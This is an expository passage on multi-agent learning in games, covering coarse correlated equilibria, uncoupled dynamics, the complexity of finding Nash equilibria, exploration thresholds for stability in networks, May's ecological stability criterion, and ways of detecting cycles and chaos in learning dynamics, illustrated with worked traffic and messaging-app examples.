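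In games where the payoffs don't cancel, the result is weaker. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a set of frequencies, one for each combination of actions, under which no agent would do better by committing to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. This means that no agent has positive regret. So if every agent has vanishing regret, the frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria in any game, though they may never settle on one equilibrium.

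The set can be very large. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that it can even contain frequencies under which agents use only *strictly dominated* actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. This happens in the following game. Every week Ana and Ben each open one of two messaging apps, and each decides whether to install a security update. An agent earns 1 point if both open the same app, 0.2 if its own phone is updated and 2 if the other's phone is updated, so updating always earns an agent more than not updating.

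Now suppose they never update, and both alternate between the apps in step. Each earns 1 point a week. If Ana had always opened app one and always updated, she would have met Ben half the time and earned 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. No fixed choice would have earned her more than she got, so she has no regret, and neither does Ben, even though they could have earned 3.2 points each.

Regret compares Ana's record only with fixed actions, not with modified versions of that record. A *correlated equilibrium* also rules out gains from such modifications, so it would exclude the example. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often say learners that minimise ordinary regret reach correlated equilibria, when they are guaranteed to reach only coarse ones.

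Many actual rules do better than the guarantee. In this game, a Hedge learner's total for "app one, updated" grows by 0.2 more each week than its total for "app one, not updated", so Ana would soon update. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) proves more generally that if two players use rules that favour actions with high past averages, and their play converges, it converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium free of dominated actions. Play may not converge, as in Shapley's game. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) does not need to assume convergence. It shows that two players who use optimistic mirror descent either reach a Nash equilibrium or end up with a record that beats every fixed action by a clear margin.

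### Rules that ignore other agents' payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, attribute the lack of a simple rule that always reaches a Nash equilibrium to missing information. They call a rule *uncoupled* if an agent may use its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not the other agents' payoffs. Q-learning, Hedge and replicator dynamics are uncoupled. The theorem does not assume that agents are rational, or even that they try to improve.

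One version of the proof uses three players who each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everybody plays heads half the time. Suppose some smooth uncoupled rule always led to equilibrium, in this game and in all games close to it. Now suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that in the new equilibrium player 1 plays heads 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. The rule must keep player 1 at 51% there. Because the rule is uncoupled, player 1's behaviour doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so in the original game she also stays at 51% when the others are at 50%. Her own deviation therefore doesn't make her move back towards 50%, and the same is true of the other two players.

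The Jacobian matrix is a three-by-three table of how fast each player's strategy moves in response to a small deviation by each player. Its diagonal entries are the players' responses to their own deviations. Small deviations all die out only if these entries add up to a negative number. Here they are all zero, so some small deviations do not die out, and the rule cannot lead to equilibrium.

The argument covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on the present. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by the same two economists, Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that randomness and a little memory can overcome this limit. If a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, agents who remember the last two rounds can find one. Each agent repeats its action if no agent changed action between those rounds and its own action was a best reply to the others. Otherwise it chooses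 at random. This search is blind, so the sixteen drivers would have to hit an eight-eight split by chance and then all happen to make the same choices on the next trip, which would take about 900 years of daily trips on average.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Another obstacle is computational. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents may randomise, but his proof gives no quick way of finding one. The search is like following a path through a maze of one-way corridors in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit. A path that starts in a room with an exit but no entrance must end somewhere. A short program can compute the next room from the current one, but the number of rooms doubles with every extra binary digit in the room labels, and nobody knows a general shortcut to the end. *PPAD* is the class of problems that can be translated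 into finding an end of a path in such a maze, given a starting room.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium in four-player games is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, even if tiny errors are allowed. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) explains that they first translated a hard geometric search problem into a network game, then translated that game into one with four players. Each agent in the network has at most three neighbours, so sparse connections alone don't make an equilibrium easy to find. An agent's probability of choosing an action represents a number, and small groups of agents have payoffs that force one number to be, for example, the sum of two others. Every equilibrium therefore carries out a computation gate by gate, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018)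 explains for the later two-player version.

If every agent's update is quick to compute, a rule that always came close to equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds would also be a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The result does not rule out a rule that gets there after an astronomical number of quick steps. Such a rule would be useless for forecasting next year's traffic, but the possibility limits what the theorem proves.

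### Can any rule always reach equilibrium?

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) tried to close the loophole with topology, the study of shapes under stretching. Their theorem covers every rule that is continuous, deterministic and without memory, including rules that use everybody's payoffs. The proof uses a two-player game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole, but the space of all strategies doesn't. If a rule led play from every starting point to the loop, the space and the loop would need the same Conley index, a quantity that reflects holes. Their indices differ, so under any such rule, play from some starting points doesn't converge to the loop.

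Papadimitriou and Piliouras, who helped prove the theorem, have since narrowed what it means in a paper with Biggar, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026). The paper points out that the theorem uses a very strict definition of convergence, which treats all the equilibria on the loop alike. Under a more ordinary definition, the rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game. The original game also depends on exact coincidences among its payoffs, which almost any small change removes.

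Milionis and colleagues also showed that, for a range of games around the original one, no rule converges to the approximate equilibria, in which agents could gain at most a little by switching. This second result seems to avoid the coincidences, but it counts a rule as converging only if the rule's resting and recurring states are exactly the whole set of approximate equilibria. A rule that reliably reached just one of them would fail this test, though it would satisfy most analysts.

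Agents can walk straight to an equilibrium only if they know where it is. Biggar and colleagues prove a theorem that formalises this objection. If agents could efficiently compute even one step of such a walk, the step would point along a line containing an equilibrium. Searching a line for an equilibrium is easy, so finding equilibria would be easy in general, and so would every other problem in PPAD. Biggar and colleagues prove a similar result for any rule with an easily computed progress score, a number that improves at every step until the agents reach equilibrium. Such a rule would make PPAD equal to its subclass CLS, which few experts believe.

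The remaining rules have steps that are easy to compute but no such score. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that these rules can't always reach equilibrium either, unless PPAD problems are easy to solve, and they show why this will be difficult to prove. The usual method would be to query the supposed rule at a moderate number of points and extract an equilibrium from the answers. But an opponent can answer every query using a standard rule that anyone could have computed, and afterwards extend those answers into a rule that converges, so the queries reveal nothing that couldn't be computed without them.

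### Games that imitate other systems

It is hard to give a general description of what learners do, even without asking whether they reach equilibrium. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that replicator dynamics in a two-player game with enough actions can imitate essentially any smooth system of equations, as closely and for as long as desired.

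The proof converts the target equations into replicator dynamics in four steps. It first replaces them with polynomials that closely approximate them, then rewrites the polynomials as equations for interacting species whose growth rates depend on products of the population sizes. Treating each product as a separate species gives the simpler Lotka–Volterra equations from ecology, and a known change of variables turns those into replicator dynamics. The number of species determines the number of actions.

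One demonstration is a game with eleven actions per player whose learning dynamics contain the Lorenz system, the standard example of chaos from weather research. The players' regret still falls to zero, so an observer who tracked only regret would miss the chaos.

Imitations that rely on approximation match for any chosen finite time, but this reveals little about behaviour in the limit of infinite time. The construction also requires both players to start with identical strategies. Even with these restrictions, we can't hope for a single theory that predicts all learners, because it would also have to predict nearly everything else.

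### Are ordinary games easier?

All these theorems concern the worst case. Someone who studies traffic or bacteria can fairly object that real payoffs aren't designed to encode the Lorenz equations. This objection works well against Milionis and colleagues' exact version, which relies on coincidences in the payoffs, and against Andrade and colleagues, whose payoffs are custom-made. It is weaker against Hart and Mas-Colell, because their three-player game stays difficult when the payoffs change slightly, and three parties with circular interests are not unusual.

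Whether equilibria are hard to compute in ordinary games depends on what "ordinary" means. Chen, Deng and Teng, who extended the hardness result to two players, also proved that, under standard assumptions, adding a small random amount to every payoff does not make the problem easy in general. But when the payoffs are entirely random, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed in 2005 that a simple search usually finds an equilibrium quickly. This is only weak evidence about learners, which don't run this search and often fail to settle in numerical studies of random games with many actions.

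Real payoffs are neither worst-case nor random. Roads produce something close to a potential game because every extra car delays the others in much the same way. To learn how far the impossibility results apply to markets or parties, researchers would have to estimate payoffs from many real systems, then work out in what share of such games a given learning rule settles within the time available, and whether that share rises or falls as agents are added. The results would describe that kind of system fairly well if the share were proved to tend to zero, but would have little bearing on it if the share were proved to tend to one.

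Biggar and colleagues propose predicting the *attractors* of replicator dynamics instead. An attractor is a set of states that learners approach and then stay in, and it can be a single point, a cycle or something more complicated. They think the prediction for a game should be the probability that the players end up in each attractor, given where they might start. They conjecture that a fast algorithm can list the attractors of any game, but they have not yet proved it.

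## Estimating stability from the payoffs and the network

Until someone finds such an algorithm, analysts can estimate whether a network of learners will settle, often from a few numbers and without tracking any of the agents. One method is to look for an amount of exploration that is always enough to make the network settle, but this is usually more than the group needs. Another is to treat the payoffs as random and calculate what a typical large network does. This gives a closer estimate for typical networks but can be wrong about a particular one.

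### Exploration that guarantees settling

Suppose that 50 people, instead of three, choose between the two messaging apps every week, and each still earns 1 point for every acquaintance who chose the same one. Hussain and colleagues prove that agents who follow the Q-learning equation in a network game settle at the same quantal response equilibrium from every starting point if all of them explore enough. Any one of these conditions is enough:

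T > D × (the agent's own number of neighbours)

T > ½ × I × (the largest number of neighbours any agent has)

T > ½ × I × (the largest eigenvalue of the network)

D is the *influence bound*, the most that the payoff of any of the agent's actions can change when one neighbour switches action. In the app game it is 1. Under this condition, people with few acquaintances can explore less than people with many.

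I is the *intensity of identical interests*, which measures how far linked agents want the same thing. For each link, add the two agents' payoffs for every combination of actions, and find the most by which the resulting table can stretch a list of numbers. I is the largest such value over all links. In the app game the table has a 2 wherever the apps match and a 0 elsewhere, so it doubles every list and I = 2. If every link is a zero-sum game, I = 0 and any T above zero will do, as Leonardos and colleagues had found. (Adding 100 points to every payoff would raise I enormously without changing anyone's behaviour, so it pays to remove such constants first.)

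The eigenvalue condition applies only if every pair of neighbours plays the same game. It uses the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. If multiplying a list of numbers by the matrix scales them all by the same factor, that factor is an *eigenvalue*. In a star network of 50 people, for example, one person knows the other 49, and they know only her. Suppose she has the number 7 and everyone else has the number 1. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each person's number with the sum of their neighbours' numbers, so she gets 49 and everyone else gets 7. Every number is now 7 times as large, so the eigenvalue is 7.

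| 50 people, I = 2 | T from the largest number of neighbours | T from the eigenvalue | Exact threshold in the app game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Star | 49 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Everyone knows everyone | 49 | 49 | 24.5 |

In a ring, T above 2 is enough for 50 people or 50 million, because each of them has only two neighbours.

The last column, which follows from the softmax formula, gives the T above which the app game has a single resting point. It is half the threshold from the eigenvalue condition. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a group that fails them may settle anyway. Ana, Ben and Cleo settled at T = 0.5, although the eigenvalue threshold for their chain is 1.41. But if Ana had started with an equally strong preference for the second app, all three would have ended up favouring that one instead.

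The proof treats exploration as a bonus for randomising, which turns a quantal response equilibrium into an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a modified game. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) outlines the main step for an earlier version of the theorem. The payoffs can push any two sets of strategies apart with a strength of at most ½ × I × the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and the bonus pulls them together with a strength of at least T. If the pull is stronger, there is only one quantal response equilibrium, and learning leads to it.

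Hussain and colleagues also ran simulations to find the actual boundary. They put a version of Shapley's game, for which I is again 2, on every link and searched for the lowest T at which the group settled from all ten starting points. In a ring, this value did not depend on the number of agents. It rose in proportion to the number of agents when all of them were linked to each other, and more slowly in a star. A nearly zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors, with I of about 0.05, needed much less exploration. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks with random links, where the exploration needed rose with the average number of neighbours but stayed low in sparse networks even with many agents. So the formulas seem to capture how the network's shape affects the exploration needed, even where they overstate the amount.

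High exploration makes people less likely to choose the better app. At T = 2, a person in the ring whose two neighbours both use the first app chooses it only 73% of the time. At T = 49 in the fully connected group, all 49 others would have to use the same app for a person to choose it 73% of the time. If the others chose at random, the apps' payoffs would typically differ by about 7 points, and the person would choose the better one only 54% of the time.

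Hussain and colleagues measure this price by how much an agent could gain by switching to its best action while the others carry on. For an agent with strategy x, the possible gain is

T × (ln of its highest probability − Σ x(a) ln x(a))

The agent from the Q-learning example, with payoffs of 1 and 0 and T = 0.5, earns 0.88 and could earn 1, so it could gain 0.12. For a fixed T, the worst-case gain grows only as the logarithm of the number of actions. The group's distance from Nash equilibrium is the largest gain available to any agent. This distance is a poor guide to how well the group is doing. Above the exact threshold in the app game, everybody chooses at random and nobody could gain by switching alone, so the distance is zero, but any two acquaintances choose the same app only half the time.

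To reduce this drawback, Hussain and colleagues suggest starting with an exploration rate T that satisfies one of the conditions, then repeatedly lowering the rate of whichever agent has most to gain. When the agents no longer settle, the operator returns to the last setting at which they did. In tests on 500 random games, each with 15 agents in a ring, this generally brought the agents closer to Nash equilibrium. The method requires an operator who can set every agent's exploration rate, which is realistic for a fleet of robots but not for a market.

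### May's criterion

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which all of an agent's neighbours push it the same way. In a large network with mixed interests, many of the pushes cancel out. The ecologist Robert May used this fact in 1972 to ask whether an ecosystem with many species can be stable. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) restates and extends his argument.

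When the numbers of S species are disturbed slightly from an equilibrium, the *community matrix* M lists the effect of each species j on the growth of each species i. It is a Jacobian matrix like the one in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof, with species in place of players. On its own, each species returns to equilibrium at rate 1, so the diagonal entries are −1. Nobody can measure all the other entries, so May made them random. Each is non-zero with probability C, and the non-zero entries are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

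The disturbance dies out if every eigenvalue of M has a negative real part. (The eigenvalues can be complex numbers. The real part is the rate at which a disturbance grows, and the imaginary part is the speed at which it oscillates.) Each species feels the effects of about SC others. Because the signs are random, these effects add up to roughly σ√(SC) instead of σSC. Random matrix theory makes this precise: for large S, the eigenvalues of the interactions alone fill a disc around zero with radius σ√(SC). The −1 on the diagonal moves the disc one unit to the left, so all of it lies on the negative side if

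σ√(SC) < 1

For 250 species with a tenth of the possible links, SC is 25 and its square root is 5, so σ must be below 0.2, meaning that a typical interaction must be weaker than a fifth of a species' own tendency to recover. With 1,000 species and the same share of links, the limit falls to 0.1. This contradicted the prevailing view among ecologists that ecosystems with more species and more links are more stable.

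The criterion covers only small disturbances. It also takes for granted that there is an equilibrium at which all the species survive.

### Predators, partners and competitors

In May's matrix, the effect of a fox on a rabbit has nothing to do with the effect of the rabbit on the fox. Allesina and Tang drop this assumption. Let τ be the correlation between the effects that two interacting species have on each other. The disc then becomes an ellipse, and the criterion becomes

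σ√(SC)(1 + τ) < 1

If every link joins a predator to its prey, the two effects always have opposite signs. The average size of a normally distributed effect is σ√(2/π), so the average product of the two effects is −(2/π)σ², which makes τ about −0.64. The limit on σ√(SC) rises from 1 to 2.75 because the feedback between predator and prey shrinks disturbances. For example, more rabbits feed more foxes, which then eat more rabbits.

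If each pair consists of either partners who help each other or competitors who harm each other, the two effects in a pair always have the same sign, so τ is +0.64 and the limit falls to 0.61. A network of partners alone is even less stable, because all the effects are positive and none cancel, so the total grows with SC instead of its square root.

| 250 species, a tenth of the possible links | Largest σ that is still stable |
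|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 0.55 |
| Random signs | 0.20 |
| Partners and competitors mixed | 0.12 |
| Partners only | 0.05 |

Allesina and Tang checked the formulas by generating 1,000 random matrices at a time and finding the largest number of species at which at least half were stable. In one predator–prey case the formula predicted 757 species and the simulation gave 745. The formulas are less accurate for small systems, as in a random case where the formula predicted 19 species and the simulation gave 26.

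The limit also depends on how the links are distributed. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review, lists a correction that lowers the limit when some species have far more links than others.

### From species to learners

The ellipse also gives an estimate for learners who choose between two actions. Let m be an agent's probability of the first action minus its probability of the second, so that m = 0 means choosing at random. If no agent has a built-in preference for either action, the Q-learning equation near m = 0 is, apart from a constant factor,

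dmᵢ/dt = Σ Aᵢⱼ mⱼ − 2T mᵢ

Aᵢⱼ is what agent i gains by choosing the first action instead of the second when agent j chooses the first. Exploration pulls each agent back towards random choice, just as a disturbed species recovers by itself. Suppose all n agents interact, the gains Aᵢⱼ have mean zero and standard deviation s, and the correlation between Aᵢⱼ and Aⱼᵢ is Γ. The right-hand edge of the ellipse then lies at s√(n − 1)(1 + Γ), so random choice is stable if

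T > ½ (1 + Γ) s √(n − 1)

Chan and Galla obtain this formula through a longer derivation that also works when agents do have preferences. They use the *Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, which *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud, 2023) introduced as a simplified picture of an economy. It is named after a physical model of magnets with random interactions. Each agent chooses between two actions and does better by matching some of the other agents and differing from the rest.

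In the 50-person example, suppose each person wants to use the same app as about half of the others and to avoid the rest. Then s = 1 and √49 = 7. If the two people in every pair agree on whether to match, Γ = 1 and T must exceed 7. If their wishes are independent, Γ = 0 and 3.5 is enough. If their wishes always conflict, Γ = −1 and any T above zero is enough. When everyone wanted to match everyone, the exact threshold was 24.5. The guarantee is 49 in all these cases except the one with conflicting wishes, so it can be seven or more times the T needed for a large mixed group.

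Competition makes it easier for a group to settle at a single point, but when T is below the threshold, it makes the group less likely to settle at all. In Chan and Galla's simulations of 100 players with low T, cooperative groups still settled, at different points depending on where they started, whereas competitive groups mostly kept moving.

Even groups that settle don't find the best outcome. Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied agents with no exploration and fully reciprocal interests (Γ = 1). In very large groups, the highest possible average reward is 1.53. The learners reached about 1.40, compared with 1.01 at a typical resting point. To reach 1.53, a planner would need to know every interaction and have computing time that grows exponentially with the number of agents. A little exploration raised the average reward, because it let the group leave mediocre resting points.

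Individual rewards are much harder to predict than the average reward. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran the same large game from two different starting points, the agents with high rewards in one run were no more likely than the others to have high rewards in the second. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) concludes from this game that complex situations are generally unlearnable and that people have to make do with satisfactory solutions, as the economist Herbert Simon argued. "Unlearnable" seems too strong a word for the group's performance, since it gets 92% of the maximum, but it is fair in the sense that an individual can't tell in advance whether she will do well.

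### Memory, actions and players

Garnier-Brun and colleagues report that long memory helps learners settle, but Galla and Farmer (2011) report the opposite in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. They gave two players 50 actions each, drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed. Players settled when they had short memories and the game was nearly zero-sum, but usually moved chaotically when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated.

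The disagreement comes from the different learning rules. Galla and Farmer's players learn like Sato and Crutchfield's, so their T is α/β and a longer memory lowers it. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' agents average their payoffs instead of adding them up, so their T is 1/β regardless of memory length. Shortening these agents' memory only makes each learning step larger, and large steps overshoot. An analyst therefore has to check both that T is high enough and that the steps are small enough.

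Galla and Farmer also compared their settings with values economists had fitted to people's decisions in experiments. The comparison suggests that real decisions may lie near or inside the chaotic region, though most of those experiments used games with few actions.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to p players, each with a very large number of actions. For unrelated payoffs, the players settle at a single point only if

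T > √(e(p − 1))

where e is 2.718 and the payoffs are in units that depend on the number of actions. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 11.5 for fifty. As in May's criterion, it grows with the square root of the number of interactions.

Zero-sum games are no longer a special case here, because learning can stay chaotic over a range of T when there are three or more players. This is consistent with Leonardos and colleagues' theorem, which covers zero-sum games made up of separate games between pairs of players, whereas each payoff in Sanders and colleagues' games depends on what all the players do jointly.

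The evidence for large groups comes from calculation, because simulations quickly become impossible as players are added. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs. With five players, Sanders and colleagues could simulate only four actions each, and the calculated boundary lay at a higher T than the simulated one. The two boundaries matched much better for two players with 50 actions each.

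Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) show in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* that learning in large populations is not necessarily unstable. They put random games on the links of a network in which every agent has the same number of neighbours. The equation for a typical agent contains the number of neighbours but not the total number of agents. In Sanders and colleagues' model, every player responds to all the others, so the number of neighbours rises with the number of players.

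### Counting best replies

If the payoff table of a two-player game is known, a quicker test is to have the players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last action. They end up at a Nash equilibrium or in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, counted how many actions belong to cycles and how many to equilibria in 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player. They then simulated six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game. The share of actions in cycles accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle.

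At least one cycle appears in 84% of games with 30 actions and unrelated payoffs, and in 97.3% of games with ten actions and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs. In these simulations, competition made settling less likely, apparently the reverse of what Galla and Farmer found. The amount of exploration probably explains this difference too. In Sanders and colleagues' units, the experience-weighted learners had a T of about 0.18, far below the threshold of 1.65 for unrelated payoffs. At such low exploration, cooperative players can settle at one of several points, while competitive players often have no point to settle at.

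*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) gives a more encouraging result about random games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If there are many players compared with the number of actions, then in nearly all such games a chain of best replies leads from any other combination of actions to every one of these equilibria. A simple uncoupled rule will therefore eventually find one. But the result is only about what happens eventually, and it covers rules designed for the purpose, so it does not show that Q-learners will get there in a useful time. It also weakens when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed fraction of games then lacks some of these chains, however many actions there are.

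### Real networks are not random

One objection to all these estimates is that the interactions in real food webs and markets are not drawn from a normal distribution. Many large ecosystems have lasted a long time, which suggests that they differ in some way from May's random matrices. *Glassy features and complex dynamics in ecological systems* (2022) describes the conflict between the theory and the complexity of nature as a long-standing puzzle.

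The kind of interaction may be part of the answer. Allesina and Tang point out that predator–prey links allow stable networks as large and complex as those ecologists observe. But the networks became less stable when they arranged these links more realistically, following two standard models of food webs. In the cascade model, species have a fixed ranking and eat only those below them. In the niche model, each species eats those within a certain range. For one set of parameters, the largest stable network shrank from 745 species to 649 in the cascade model and 295 in the niche model. A large share of weak interactions, which ecologists often credit with stabilising food webs, also made predator–prey networks less stable. These comparisons give every link the same average strength. In nature, a species with many kinds of prey probably depends less on each one, which could restore some of the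 lost stability.

At least one realistic feature makes a group of learners more stable. Chan and Galla gave each player a random preference for one of the two actions, as people have in most real choices, and the region with a single resting point grew. Players with a strong preference hardly respond to the others, so they pass on less of any disturbance. When taking part is costly, letting more of the players sit out a round can first make the group less stable and then, past some point, more stable again.

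Pangallo and colleagues concede that real games are not random, but they draw a different lesson from this than ecologists do. Ecologists can see that ecosystems persist, so they have stability to explain. Nobody knows in advance whether a market or an election campaign will settle, so the random model at least shows how much we take for granted when we assume equilibrium. This seems to me a good reason to doubt the assumption, but it is not evidence that a given market is unstable. Laboratory communities of bacteria allow a more direct test of May's prediction, because the experimenter chooses how many species to combine.

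An analyst who has measured the interactions doesn't need to assume they are random. A computer can find the eigenvalues of a matrix for 250 species almost instantly. Filling in the matrix is harder because it has 62,250 entries besides the diagonal. If measuring them all is impractical, the signs of the two effects in each pair of species are probably the best place to start, because the signs alone can change the largest stable σ from 0.12 to 0.55.

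## Recognising cycles and chaos, and predicting what remains predictable

If a group of learners is still changing when the observations end, it may be settling slowly, repeating a cycle, moving chaotically or reacting to random shocks. *Chaos* is bounded motion that never repeats and in which tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails. These four cases call for different forecasts, but they can look much the same in a plot of a few weeks.

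### Two unequal roads

Suppose a large population of drivers chooses between two roads every day, and a share x of them takes road one. The trip takes 30x minutes on road one and 70(1 − x) minutes on road two. Both take 21 minutes when x = 0.7, so the equilibrium share b is 0.7. All the drivers use Hedge with step size ε. The difference between the two travel times is 100(x − 0.7), so the Hedge formula shortens to

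new x = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

with a = 100ε. Drivers who learn twice as fast double a. So does a population twice as large, because every trip then takes twice as long at the same split.

The formula is easier to analyse in terms of the log-odds L = ln(x/(1 − x)), which turn it into a subtraction:

new L = L − a(x − b)

A small change in L changes x by x(1 − x) times as much. One day of learning therefore multiplies a small difference in L by

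1 − a x(1 − x)

At the equilibrium, where x = b, this is the factor 1 − a b(1 − b), which must stay above −1 for the drivers to settle. For b = 0.7, the limit given earlier for a, 2/(b(1 − b)), is about 9.5. If ε = 0.08, then a = 8 and the drivers settle, but 20% more traffic would prevent them from settling.

| Share on road one | a = 8 | a = 10 | a = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
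| Day 1 | 0.769 | 0.803 | 0.871 |
| Day 2 | 0.657 | 0.593 | 0.343 |
| Day 3 | 0.730 | 0.810 | 0.991 |
| Day 4 | 0.680 | 0.587 | 0.585 |
| Day 5 | 0.714 | 0.815 | 0.888 |
| Day 6 | 0.691 | 0.582 | 0.321 |
| Long run | settles at 0.700 | alternates between 0.827 and 0.573 | irregular |

### Telling the cases apart

Slow convergence is easy to mistake for a cycle. At a = 9.4 the drivers settle, but the factor at the equilibrium is −0.974, so the gap takes 26 days to halve, and for the first few weeks they seem to alternate between two states. Comparing the size of the swings over successive periods distinguishes the two cases, because the swings keep shrinking towards zero in slow convergence but level off in a cycle.

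To tell a cycle from chaos, run the system twice from nearly the same starting point. With a = 15, starting shares of 0.600 and 0.601 lead to these results:

| Day | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.585 | 0.581 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.009 |
| 12 | 0.429 | 0.378 | 0.051 |
| 16 | 0.452 | 0.308 | 0.144 |

With a = 8 or a = 10, the gap would shrink towards zero instead.

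The *Lyapunov exponent* λ is the average rate at which such a gap grows, measured while the gap is still tiny. For the two roads it is the long-run average of

ln |1 − a x(1 − x)|

The exponent is −0.39 per day at a = 8 and −0.23 at a = 10, so nearby runs come together. At a = 15 it is about +0.3, so a small gap between runs grows tenfold roughly every eight days. Measuring today's traffic ten times more accurately would therefore extend the forecast by only about eight days.

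A system with several variables has several Lyapunov exponents, and the largest one is used to test for chaos. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) counts motion as chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and it stays within bounds. The motion must be bounded because quantities that grow without limit also move apart. In equations for smooth change, such as replicator dynamics, the largest exponent of a stable cycle is zero, so a small positive estimate is not clear evidence of chaos. Plots alone can also mislead. In *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), paths that appear to follow a closed loop are chaotic for some settings.

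Rerunning a simulation from exactly the same starting point can distinguish noise from chaos. If the runs differ, chance must be involved, because chaos alone would reproduce the same path. Nobody can rerun real traffic, but an analyst can plot each day's share against the next day's. In the chaotic example, all the points lie on a single curve, however irregular the sequence looks, whereas independent random shocks produce a shapeless cloud. This test works less well with more variables, because similar days become rare.

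Noise can also hide a cycle. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had people play repeatedly against randomly assigned opponents. The group as a whole kept cycling, whereas in equilibrium the players would choose at random and the group would have no preferred direction of change.

### Varying one parameter

A *bifurcation diagram* shows a system's long-run behaviour for many values of one parameter. For each value, the analyst runs the system for a long time, discards the early part and plots the states that follow. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, discard 20,000 steps and plot the next 100. One dot means the system settled, two dots mean a two-day cycle, and a smear suggests chaos.

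For b = 0.7, the diagram has a single branch up to a = 9.5 and two branches from there to about 12.9. The cycle then doubles to four days, and further doublings lead to chaos. At some higher values of a, regular cycles reappear. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for b = 0.5 the behaviour never becomes more complex than a two-day cycle, however large a becomes, so the sixteen drivers with two equal roads could never become chaotic in this model.

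The starting point can also determine which cycle the system settles into. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, Bielawski and colleagues found both a stable four-day cycle and a stable six-day cycle. They explain that if a is above 4, every stable cycle attracts at least one of the two starting shares ½ ± √(¼ − 1/a), so one run from each share is enough to find all the stable cycles.

This shortcut depends on the system having only one variable. Metaxas and Sapsis add a second, the drivers' memory of how risky road one is. The equilibrium can then be stable even though the system behaves chaotically forever when it starts further away. A test that only nudges the system away from equilibrium would miss this chaos.

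A system can also be proven chaotic without anyone observing the chaos. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every b other than 0.5, a large enough a produces cycles of every length and infinitely many starting points whose paths keep approaching each other and separating again. But these starting points can be so rare that a random choice almost never picks one. Bielawski and colleagues show that if b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms, almost every starting point leads to a stable n-day cycle once a is large enough. For b = 0.7, the traffic would then almost always settle into a pattern that repeats every ten days, even though the system is chaotic under the theorem's definition.

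### Rock-paper-scissors

In Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, two players learn rock-paper-scissors by replicator dynamics. A win pays 1 and a loss −1. A tie pays ε to the first player and −ε to the second, so the game is always zero-sum. (This ε is a payoff, not a step size.)

The state has four independent variables, too many to plot directly, so Sato and colleagues used a *Poincaré section*, which records only the points where a path crosses a chosen surface. In regular motion these points lie along smooth curves, while in chaotic motion they scatter over an area. In the ordinary game, with ε = 0, all the paths they tried were regular. When they raised ε to 0.25 and 0.5, some of the same starting states led to chaos.

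Starting strategies that lead to regular motion lie close to ones that lead to chaos. In one set of runs with ε = 0.5, the first player began by playing rock half the time and paper 1% of the time, and the largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.062. When the player began with 5% paper instead, the exponent was 0.0002, which is zero within the accuracy of the calculation. So even an observer who knows the game and the learning rule exactly can't tell whether the motion will be regular or chaotic without knowing the starting strategies precisely.

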